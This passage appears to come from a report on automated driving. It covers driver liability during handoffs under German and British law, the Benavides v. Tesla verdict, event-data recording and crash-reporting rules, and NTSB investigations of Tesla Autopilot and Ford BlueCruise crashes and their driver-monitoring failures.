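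Germany's requirement that the car refuse a dangerous manoeuvre might not have helped in Austin. It works when the car detects a danger that the supervisor has missed, such as the cyclist coming round the van. The Austin car requested help because its reading of the signals was uncertain, so it had no reliable observation with which to check the assistant's answer. A second assistant could check any answer that would send a car past a school bus. The car has already stopped, so the extra wait would do little harm.

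## Who is legally responsible before, during and after a handoff

If the Waymo car that drove past a stopped school bus in Austin had hit a child, a court would have had to divide responsibility between the remote assistant who gave the wrong answer and the company whose car relied on it. The same problem arises whenever a car hands control to someone inside it. Criminal law determines whom the state may punish for bad driving, and civil law determines who must pay the victims, so the two can hold different parties responsible for the same crash.

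Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in June 2017 to deal with this. Before then, Level 3 driving was unlawful or at least legally doubtful, according to a Bundestag research paper (2018). Britain followed with the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The two countries treat the commuter in her traffic jam quite differently.

### While the system is driving

Under section 1a of the German Act, as reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, anyone who activates a Level 3 function and uses it to control the car is still its driver, even while she is not steering. Section 1b lets her turn her attention away from the traffic and the controls, so she may read a newspaper, provided she stays alert enough to take over when she must.

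This does not make her guilty of everything the car does, because German criminal law requires personal fault. If the system hits the car in front while she is reading, a prosecutor has to show that she broke one of her own duties. One of these is to take over, even without a transition demand, if she notices that the conditions for using the system no longer hold or if obvious circumstances should have made her notice. If the car is weaving and other drivers are sounding their horns, the lack of an alarm doesn't excuse her. The duty provides some backup when the system misses a problem and gives no warning, but she has to guess how much she must notice while reading.

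In Germany, the car's registered keeper must compensate victims whether or not the driver was at fault, so victims do not have to wait for a court to decide that question. The keeper's liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €10 million if the automated function caused the damage, twice the usual limit. The driver is also liable unless she can show she was not at fault.

Britain's Act creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge". The commuter has this role if an authorised feature is engaged and she is in the car, in a position to control it, but not controlling it. She then commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven, such as speeding or running a red light.

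For other purposes she still counts as the driver. She can be convicted of being drunk or unlicensed, and she would probably break the law by holding a phone, unless ministers use their power to change that rule. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, nor does it protect a user who has tampered with the car so that the feature works where it shouldn't. If she moves to the back seat, she keeps a driver's duties but no longer fits the definition of a user-in-charge, so she seems to lose the immunity.

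According to the law firm Shoosmiths, responsibility for the way the vehicle drives passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", which will typically be the manufacturer. Every authorised car must have one, and a public register will identify it, according to another law firm, SHMA. Regulators will be able to fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, but it is not prosecuted for careless driving in the user's place. Under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, insurers compensate the victims and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

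### From the demand to the takeover

When the system issues a transition demand, a German driver must take over "unverzüglich", which in German law means without culpable delay. The car must leave her enough time, but the Act doesn't specify how many seconds. In *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), Germany's consumer federation, vzbv, objected that the draft didn't define a timely request, and asked for compulsory technical measures to keep drivers within the system's intended use.

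The ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 applies to the car and does not set how long the driver may take to respond. If she keeps reading an article for nine seconds and the car then crashes, a German court could still find that she delayed too long.

In Britain, she would be immune for those nine seconds. Each demand comes with a "transition period", and the immunity lasts until it ends. The Act does not fix the length of this period, which will depend on the requirements for each authorised feature. This arrangement fits the research on takeovers quite well, because it does not hold the driver responsible during the seconds when she is least likely to understand the traffic around her, but it also gives her less legal reason to hurry.

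If the period runs out and she has not taken over, she loses the immunity. Prosecutors must still prove an offence, and the car's behaviour counts as hers only if she in fact brought it about. She keeps the immunity, however, if the harm results from the car's failure to meet its requirements for dealing with an unresponsive user, such as stopping safely. But if the car stops in a live lane and she chooses to walk away, she can be prosecuted for leaving it there.

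Once she takes the wheel, both countries treat her as an ordinary driver. The British Act adds a rule for crashes that result from what the car did before she took over. If the system let the car get too close to a truck and she hits it a second after taking over, she is still immune, provided that her driving since taking over has met the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances".

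A court would have to decide whether the circumstances include having just looked up from a newspaper. Gold and colleagues found that people drive worse just after a takeover, so this rule will not protect the commuter much if courts compare her with someone who was watching the road throughout.

To claim the immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant time and had not let a transition period run out. She could hardly do so without the car's data.

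The provisions on the user-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and ministers have to bring them into force separately. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026, but its target for the full scheme was the second half of 2027. On that timetable, a British driver in late 2026 cannot yet rely on the immunity.

Under UN Regulation 171, by contrast, the driver remains responsible before, during and after a handoff. Courts therefore don't have to work out who was in charge at the time of a crash, but the rule can lead them to overlook the system's part in it.

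### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this danger after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had limited control over the automation takes the blame for an accident, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, put the aircraft into a stall. In both accidents the people at the controls made serious mistakes, but designers had decided how much information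 and practice those people would get.

The idea is easy to overuse. An operator who had little control may still have done something plainly wrong, and she is still partly to blame even if the manufacturer is too. Applying the idea fairly means asking what the operator could have done and whether anyone else was held responsible for the design.

The best-known case is probably that of Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator in an Uber car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was driving itself at night, and Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road. Police concluded that Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it. In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, although safety investigators later found serious failings in the company's precautions.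 Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation.

Vasquez seems to have had some real control over the car, since she had a steering wheel and a brake pedal and Uber was paying her to watch the road. If the police were right about the phone, she did more than let her mind wander. But Uber had designed her job, which was to spend hours watching a machine that rarely needed help, and Bainbridge thought people could barely do that. The crumple zone is easier to see in the outcome, because the only person convicted was the one with the least say over how the car and the job worked.

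A second case involved an ordinary motorist, Kevin Aziz Riad. In December 2019 his Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter, and he received probation after pleading no contest. A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel, so the monitoring system had apparently detected no problem.

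Riad had a clear legal duty and could have braked, but Tesla had chosen a check that a driver could pass while missing a red light. The criminal case against him was not designed to examine Tesla's choice. A civil jury can examine it because it can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A federal jury in Miami did so in August 2025. This was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent the case to trial, details the facts.

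On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home along a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. The car displayed a message 66 seconds before the crash that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal, but it kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

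The road ended at a junction. The car detected a stop sign, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert. The driver was looking at the floor, so the alert was of little use. The car was travelling at 62 mph and was about 46 metres from the Tahoe, and even an attentive driver would have struggled to take over in that time. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck two people who had stopped to look at the stars. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

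Much of the evidence counted against McGee. He admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Drivers can evidently accept that they are responsible and still expect the car to prevent a crash.

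The evidence against Tesla concerned what it let drivers do. Its manual said the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In the three months he owned the car, McGee lost the use of Autopilot 23 times for ignoring warnings, which the court called "strikeouts". He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last journey he already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The compulsory lockout in Regulation 171 has a similar weakness.

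Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before the trial. The claims that Autopilot's design was defective and its warnings inadequate went to the jury, which assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla.

The jury assessed the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owes 33 per cent. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that Benavides Leon's parents were awarded $59 million for their pain and suffering, including $19.5 million from Tesla. Tesla owes Angulo $23.1 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, even though the jury thought McGee was twice as much to blame. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs earlier.

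Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit applied to Tesla's share, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The case was still pending in August, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

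### Whether responsibility should follow the driver or the designer

Tesla's defence rests on the old and fairly persuasive idea that people take more care when they will be held responsible for the result. Tesla told the court that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The driver is also the last person able to prevent a crash. Both sides in Benavides accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid that crash in the final five seconds. If drivers expected the manufacturer to take the blame, some might well pick up their phones more often.

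It is hard to measure how much the threat of blame keeps people attentive, because drivers who behave well for fear of prosecution never appear in court records. The threat probably works best on choices, such as whether to reach for a phone at 62 mph, and it can do much less to stop a driver's mind from wandering. No penalty would have helped the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiment, since they were already trying to do what the researchers had asked.

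Others argue instead that liability should fall on the party that can design the handoff. A manufacturer decides where the system will switch on, what its sensors check and how many warnings a driver may ignore, and it can change all of this for every car it has sold, while a driver can improve only her own behaviour. The plaintiffs in Benavides argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane.

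In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019, that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge of its time, and that a company punished for leaving out a second safety feature will hesitate to offer the first. They also point out that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake when nothing is there and be hit from behind.

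The point about braking is a good one, and Ford made a similar trade-off when it limited how BlueCruise responds to stationary vehicles. But the point does not apply to the driver-monitoring camera or the map of permitted roads, since neither causes phantom braking. General Motors had offered both in Super Cruise since 2017, so they were available, if not yet common. The NTSB had also recommended in 2017 that carmakers limit driver-assistance systems to suitable roads and monitor drivers better, and Tesla did not respond.

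It is harder to show that the missing features caused the crash. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign. Another thought that the stricter lockout Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would already have been suspended from using Autopilot that day. That makes the 23 strikeouts the strongest part of the case against Tesla, since the company had a record of McGee's behavior and did not need to foresee how a typical driver might behave.

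A division of fault like the jury's is therefore more convincing than either argument alone, because it leaves the driver with most of the blame for his choice and gives the manufacturer a reason to stop tolerating such choices. Tesla has a better chance of success in challenging the size of the punitive award. The Chamber cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to let the plaintiff in another Autopilot case seek punitive damages at all.

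Florida's legislature may also limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. A bill to do so died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it. Britain's Act moves responsibility to the designer only for cars authorised to drive themselves. Vasquez was testing a prototype, and Riad and McGee were supervising Level 2 systems, so none would have qualified for the Act's immunity.

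## Recording and reporting who was in control

To claim immunity, a British driver would need data that exist only if the manufacturer designed the car to record them. Regulators need similar data on thousands of cars to notice when a system's handoffs keep going wrong.

### What a Level 3 car must record

UN Regulation 157 requires every car with an automated lane keeping system to have a recorder that shows how the system and the driver interacted. The recorder must store an entry whenever the system switches on or off, issues a transition demand, starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, performs an emergency manoeuvre, suppresses the driver's input, or detects a collision or a severe failure. Many entries must also include a reason. For a transition demand, the record must distinguish between a motorway exit, an unexpected event, a system fault, an unavailable driver and an unfastened seat belt.

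Each entry includes the date and the time in whole seconds, accurate to within one second. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version the car was running, since an update can change how it drives.

Suppose the commuter's car hits a truck. Its recorder might show that the system switched on at 17:42:10, issued a transition demand for an unplanned event at 18:05:31, and switched off at 18:05:38 because she steered, and that the car detected a collision at 18:05:39. A court could tell from these entries that the system had driven for 23 minutes, that she took over about seven seconds after the demand, and that she had been driving for about a second when the car hit the truck. The British rule on crashes just after a takeover depends on this kind of evidence.

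The recorder stores only whole seconds, so a recorded gap of one second could be anything up to almost two. A car at 130 km/h travels about 70 metres in that time. If several entries share the same second, the record must show their order, so the court could at least tell whether she steered before or after the impact.

The required list does not include where the driver was looking, or the warnings that the car gives an unresponsive driver before it issues a transition demand. If a commuter dozed off five times and woke at each warning, the required record would not show it. The listed reasons for switching off also do not include the driver taking back control by holding the wheel and looking at the road, although the regulation accepts this as a way to take over. Manufacturers may record more than the minimum, and a careful one probably would.

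The data must survive an impact as severe as those in UN crash tests, and must remain readable if the car loses its main power supply. Investigators can read them through the diagnostic port that mechanics use, and the manufacturer must provide instructions. The recorder must be protected against tampering and may overwrite old entries only when its memory is full. According to a note to the 2023 text, the UN working party was considering a capacity of 2,500 time stamps to cover six months of use, or about 14 a day.

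The regulation leaves it to national law to decide who may read the data, so the rights of police, insurers and the driver can differ between countries. A log of when somebody was driving is sensitive, partly because it could help to convict her. The regulation therefore allows for laws that require the removal of dates, times and identifying details when someone retrieves the entries together with the car's crash data. The file then gives only the number of seconds between each entry and the crash. This still shows who was in control, but it makes the entries harder to match precisely with phone records, which investigators may need to do if they suspect that the driver was texting.

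The UN's new rules for automated driving systems will also require recorders and continuous monitoring after sale, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

### What an American car need not record

American rules cover an older device, the event data recorder, which stores readings such as speed from the moments around a crash. The rules do not require cars to have one, but any recorder must meet a federal standard. NHTSA estimates that 99.5 per cent of 2021 models can record such data. In December 2024 it extended the required recording time from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the frequency from two readings a second to ten.

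The standard still does not require the recorder to store whether automation was on, as the NTSB pointed out in its BlueCruise report. A recorder that meets the standard may therefore show that nobody braked, but not whether a person or a computer was controlling the speed.

Ford chose to store more than this, but the investigators still had trouble. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have recorded BlueCruise's status captured nothing. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police photographs showed its hazard lights flashing afterwards. The car also sent data to Ford over a mobile network, but these data ended five and a half minutes before the crash. In Philadelphia the module worked, but Ford had designed it to keep only the last two seconds before impact.

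The NTSB needed Ford's help to read the data, and Ford had to get a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system. Without this help, neither the NTSB nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was on.

The European Union requires more. Since July 2024, all new passenger cars there have needed a recorder that stores the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, according to the NTSB. The requirement covers adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering, which together make up a Level 2 system, though it does not mention Level 2 by name. This partly makes up for Regulation 171's lack of a data storage section like the one in Regulation 157.

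### What manufacturers must report

Investigators can use a recorder to explain a particular crash, but regulators rely on reports from manufacturers to find patterns across many crashes. In countries that apply Regulation 171, manufacturers must monitor their Level 2 systems in use and notify the approval authority of serious crashes, according to UNECE. In the United States, the duty to report comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in June 2021 and has amended three times. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025.

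| | Regulation 171 | Standing General Order (Level 2 cars) |
|---|---|---|
| System on within | 5 seconds before the crash | 30 seconds before the crash |
| Events that trigger a report | An injury needing medical assistance, or deployment of the car's airbags or similar devices | A death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck, or an airbag deployed in any vehicle involved |
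| Deadline | "As soon as practical" | Five calendar days after the company has notice |
| Distance driven with the system | Reported yearly | Not required |

The longer American window matters most for handoffs. A car at 70 mph travels about 156 metres in 5 seconds and 939 metres in 30. If the commuter switches off her Level 2 system, steers clumsily and hits a barrier 12 seconds later, the American order covers the crash but Regulation 171 does not. NHTSA also treats a system as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on and it did not engage, so the order also covers crashes in which the driver wrongly believed the car was steering.

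Under Regulation 171, the first notice of a crash may give little more than its place, time and type. The manufacturer must then investigate whether the system was involved. If the system was a likely cause, the manufacturer must tell the authority about any design changes it intends to make, and the authority informs its counterparts in other countries if a remedy is necessary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the World Forum has since voted 41 to none to adopt guidance on sharing incident information through an online database.

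The manufacturer's yearly report must also state how many times its cars responded to an unavailable driver, and how often and why the system switched itself off. These figures are valuable because they include failures of supervision that did not end in a crash. NHTSA collects nothing comparable under the American order, and has declined to add near-misses because of the extra work for companies.

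The 2025 amendment reduced that work. Companies previously had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), NHTSA explains that the deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. The amendment also ended duplicate reports, and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

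These changes probably do little harm to safety, but another may do more. A Level 2 crash no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed away, although the NTSB's 2026 report still lists towing as a trigger. If a Level 2 car hits a barrier and needs towing, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, NHTSA may never find out. Because of this change, a fall in reports after June 2025 would not necessarily mean there were fewer crashes.

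### Why Tesla filed most of the reports

The NTSB examined the Level 2 reports that manufacturers filed between July 2021 and December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439 of them, about 85 per cent. The next two manufacturers filed 99 and 60, eight others filed between 10 and 31 each, and nine filed fewer than ten.

Much of this difference comes from how companies learn about crashes. Telematics, the data that cars send to the company automatically, was the source for 83 per cent of Tesla's reports. A manufacturer without telematics has to wait for a customer, a lawyer or a journalist to tell it about a crash.

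Ford learned of the San Antonio crash, which killed one person, nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash, which killed two, about a month later, when NTSB investigators asked for details. Ford's telematics did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed. The Philadelphia car had automatically called emergency services, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford reported both crashes to NHTSA once it knew about them, as the order requires.

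A high count can therefore reflect better detection rather than more crashes. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. One detects 90 of them by telematics, and the other learns of five from complaints and news stories. The first would appear 18 times as dangerous.

But better detection may not explain the whole difference. If 83 per cent of Tesla's reports came from telematics, about 415 did not, still four times as many as the next manufacturer filed in total. Tesla may have more Level 2 cars on the road, its owners may use the system more, or its cars may crash more often per mile. The American data cannot separate these explanations, because companies do not report how far people drive with the system on. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not designed for such comparisons.

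The low report counts are harder to believe than the high one, because lane centring is common outside Tesla. It was on 54 per cent of 2023 models from manufacturers that represent 80 per cent of American passenger vehicles, not including Tesla. Some of the nine companies with fewer than ten reports may sell very few cars, but the NTSB is surely right that Level 2 crashes are underreported.

The order gives companies little reason to improve this. A company must report any crash of which it has "notice", which includes unverified allegations from any source, such as a news story. But it has no duty to install crash-detection equipment, and if it does install it, it will file more reports and probably attract more scrutiny. Regulation 171 has a milder version of the same weakness. It requires manufacturers to report only the occurrences they become aware of, but they must also run a monitoring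 programme.

In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the order's criteria. Much of the technology is already in use. Sixteen manufacturers offer free automatic crash notification on at least some 2024 models in the United States, and the EU has required it since 2018.

### The industry's objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most new cars sold in the United States, has asked NHTSA to stop requiring Level 2 reports. It argues that reporting takes far more time than the agency estimates. NHTSA expects about 3,704 initial Level 2 reports a year and allows two hours for each, or 172 hours a year for each of 43 companies. The Alliance says companies must examine every crash they learn about to find the ones they have to report. Between 2018 and 2022,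 manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under an older and narrower reporting rule.

The Alliance is right that NHTSA counts the wrong thing, but the cost still looks modest. If each of those 18,000 cases took an hour to check, the industry would need about nine full-time employees for the work. The true number is higher because the order defines "notice" more broadly, and it will grow as Level 2 spreads. Even ten times as much work would be a small expense for an industry that the Alliance says drives almost $1.5 trillion of economic activity a year.

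The Alliance also complains that the data lack context, such as the number of vehicles or miles driven. This is a fair criticism, but it better supports collecting mileage than ending the reports. The Alliance expects NHTSA to learn enough from owners' complaints and the older reports. NHTSA answers that the older reports arrive only quarterly, do not identify cars with Level 2 systems, and cover a death only if somebody has made a claim or alleged a defect. The agency has kept the Level 2 requirement, which it says has informed numerous investigations. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential.

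If NHTSA keeps the order, the Alliance wants it to adopt the five-second window from Regulation 171 for both Level 2 and more automated cars. This would especially weaken the evidence on Level 3, because the data would leave out a driver who took control and crashed six seconds later. The Alliance argues more convincingly that a duty covering most new cars should go through formal rulemaking with public comment. NHTSA says it plans to turn the order into a regulation.

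Companies can protect trade secrets by asking NHTSA to withhold three items from the public: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and all or part of the written account of the crash. NHTSA reviews each request and treats everything else on the form as public, reasoning that such information is already widely available in police reports and crash databases. A written account might well reveal something about a design, but a manufacturer seems to lose little by disclosing that a car was outside its domain, especially if the owner's manual describes where the system should be used. That disclosure is also one of the most useful facts for outsiders trying to learn whether drivers are using the system in places it cannot handle.

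### The rulemaking that NHTSA dropped

Better reporting will not help much if the car has not recorded the relevant data. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB recommended that the Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand crashes involving automation, and that NHTSA use this definition as a benchmark for new cars. The department's plans for autumn 2024 included a notice about adding such data to the standard for event data recorders, but NHTSA cancelled it in 2025.

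The notice would have been only a first step, and a binding rule could have taken years. The NTSB still called the agencies' inaction "alarming", because manufacturers already have to record comparable data in Europe. It closed its 2017 recommendations, judging the response to them unacceptable, and issued a new one. This asks NHTSA to require Level 2 cars to record when the system was available, when it was engaged or failed to switch on, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults.

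Adding the alerts would be especially useful, because they would show how often a car had warned its driver before a crash. NHTSA plans to write the Standing General Order into regulation, which could make crash reporting permanent. But unless the agency also changes the recorder standard, companies will still have to report on systems whose status their cars may not have recorded.

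## What crash investigators found

The NTSB has investigated fatal crashes involving driving automation since 2016, and its reports describe what each monitoring system recorded while the driver was not watching the road. In the early Tesla crashes, the car checked only for a hand on the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise also tracked the driver's eyes, but in 2024 two drivers using it still hit stopped cars at more than 70 mph without braking.

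### From Williston to Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The car, travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot, went under the trailer, and its driver died. Neither he nor the car had braked. Autopilot monitored his engagement by measuring the force he applied to the steering wheel, and the NTSB reports that it detected force for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also faulted Tesla's design for letting him disengage for so long on a road the system was not meant for.

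This was the first fatal crash in the United States involving a Level 2 system. Afterwards the NTSB asked carmakers to stop these systems from working in unsuitable conditions and to find a better way to check that drivers are engaged than measuring force on the wheel.

On 23 March 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane into the space between the motorway and an exit. The car sped up and hit a concrete barrier's crash cushion at about 71 mph, killing the driver. He had been playing a game on his phone, and the car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB included both Autopilot's steering and the driver's distraction in the probable cause, and listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. It then asked NHTSA and SAE to develop performance standards for driver monitoring.

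Five days earlier, Uber's test car had killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also delayed emergency braking by one second to reduce false alarms. A camera filmed the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, but it gave her no warnings, and Uber rarely reviewed the footage.

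The NTSB found that Vasquez's phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its lack of precautions against their complacency. This was the first of these investigations to look closely at how a company managed people whose whole job was to watch the automation. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing such cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment.

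The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one at Williston, as the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, noted in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*. A truck crossed in front of a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph, and the car's driver died. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier. The car detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight seconds, which was too short a time to trigger a warning. The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also said NHTSA had contributed by not developing a way to verify that manufacturers had built in adequate safeguards. If Tesla had limited Autopilot to suitable roads, as the NTSB asked in 2017, the driver could not have switched it on there.

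### San Antonio

With its mapped highways and its camera, BlueCruise already had the two safeguards that the NTSB had asked other carmakers for.

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E home to Houston on Interstate 10 in hands-free mode. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit, and the Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered to avoid the crash.

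The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication, and he may have been unconscious. But the road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for nearly 400 metres, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had approached it a little earlier and changed lanes in time.

The monitoring system recorded where the Ford driver looked during the last five seconds. He looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. His glances at the road total one second. (Another passage in the NTSB's report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, the length of his longest single glance at the road.) The system nevertheless classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

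BlueCruise issued an alert when the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the camera detected the driver's eyes on the road for even 0.2 seconds, the count normally went back to zero. This driver's longest look at the screen in those last five seconds was 1.6 seconds, so he never came close to triggering an alert. Each look was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for in-car screens.

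UN Regulation 171 uses the same two figures, so a car with Ford's timer could meet the regulation's basic limits, but not its separate requirement for a strategy against repeated short glances.

A 0.2-second glance gives a driver very little time to notice a stopped car. In one laboratory experiment that the NTSB cites, people watched brief clips of road scenes, only 1 per cent of which contained a hazard. They missed 57 per cent of the sudden, obvious hazards. People do much better when they expect a hazard in half the clips, but a driver on a quiet motorway at night has no reason to expect one. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

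BlueCruise had alerted him twice for longer looks away from the road, first 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and already in view. The alert did not escalate, so he presumably looked up, as intended. He then went back to the screen. The NTSB calculates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

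Euro NCAP's test for driver monitoring is stricter. It requires a warning when the driver looks away for three seconds, or when shorter glances add up to ten seconds within any 30. The running total resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. A system built to this standard would have given the San Antonio driver his last long-glance warning at least two seconds sooner. It is harder to tell whether the running total would have triggered another warning in time, because the records do not show whether he looked at the road for two full seconds between the alerts.

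The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction, likely from the navigation display, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position as contributing factors.

It is reasonable to infer that the driver relied too heavily on the automation, since a driver who spent half of every minute looking at a screen would soon drift out of his lane if nothing else were steering. It remains an inference because he declined an interview through his lawyer, and people also look at navigation screens when driving by hand.

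### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise hands-free on Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The woman's Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and drove it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out. Again, neither the Mach-E's driver nor its automation had braked or steered.

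This driver had less time than the one in San Antonio. The bend in the road limited her view of the Elantra to about 160 metres, or five seconds at her speed. At 45 mph she would have had almost eight seconds. A car ahead of her that swerved round the stopped vehicles may also have hidden them until late, but the Ford's recorded data did not go back far enough for investigators to tell.

She was also drunk. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had used cannabis too, which may have worsened her impairment. Ford designed the BlueCruise camera to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment.

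Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the system had alerted her for looking away. But for the last five seconds it recorded her as looking at the windscreen and classified her as attentive, this time with high confidence. The camera saved one photograph, taken two seconds before impact. It shows her sitting upright with her eyes open and her forearms apparently resting on the steering wheel. She is holding a dark rectangular object in her left hand, but only the bottom of it is in the picture.

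In November 2024, investigators tested whether the system could have mistaken looking at a phone for looking at the road. At a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, they put a volunteer in a parked Mach-E and adjusted the seat and steering column until the camera's view of him matched the photograph. He held a phone at the top of the wheel, first upright and then sideways, and looked at it and at markers on and just below the windscreen. Ford connected a display that showed how the system classified each look.

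| Where the volunteer looked | How the system classified it |
|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone at the top of the wheel, upright or sideways | Front windshield |
| Markers on the windscreen | Front windshield |
| Markers just below the windscreen | Instruments, except once, when it alternated between the two |

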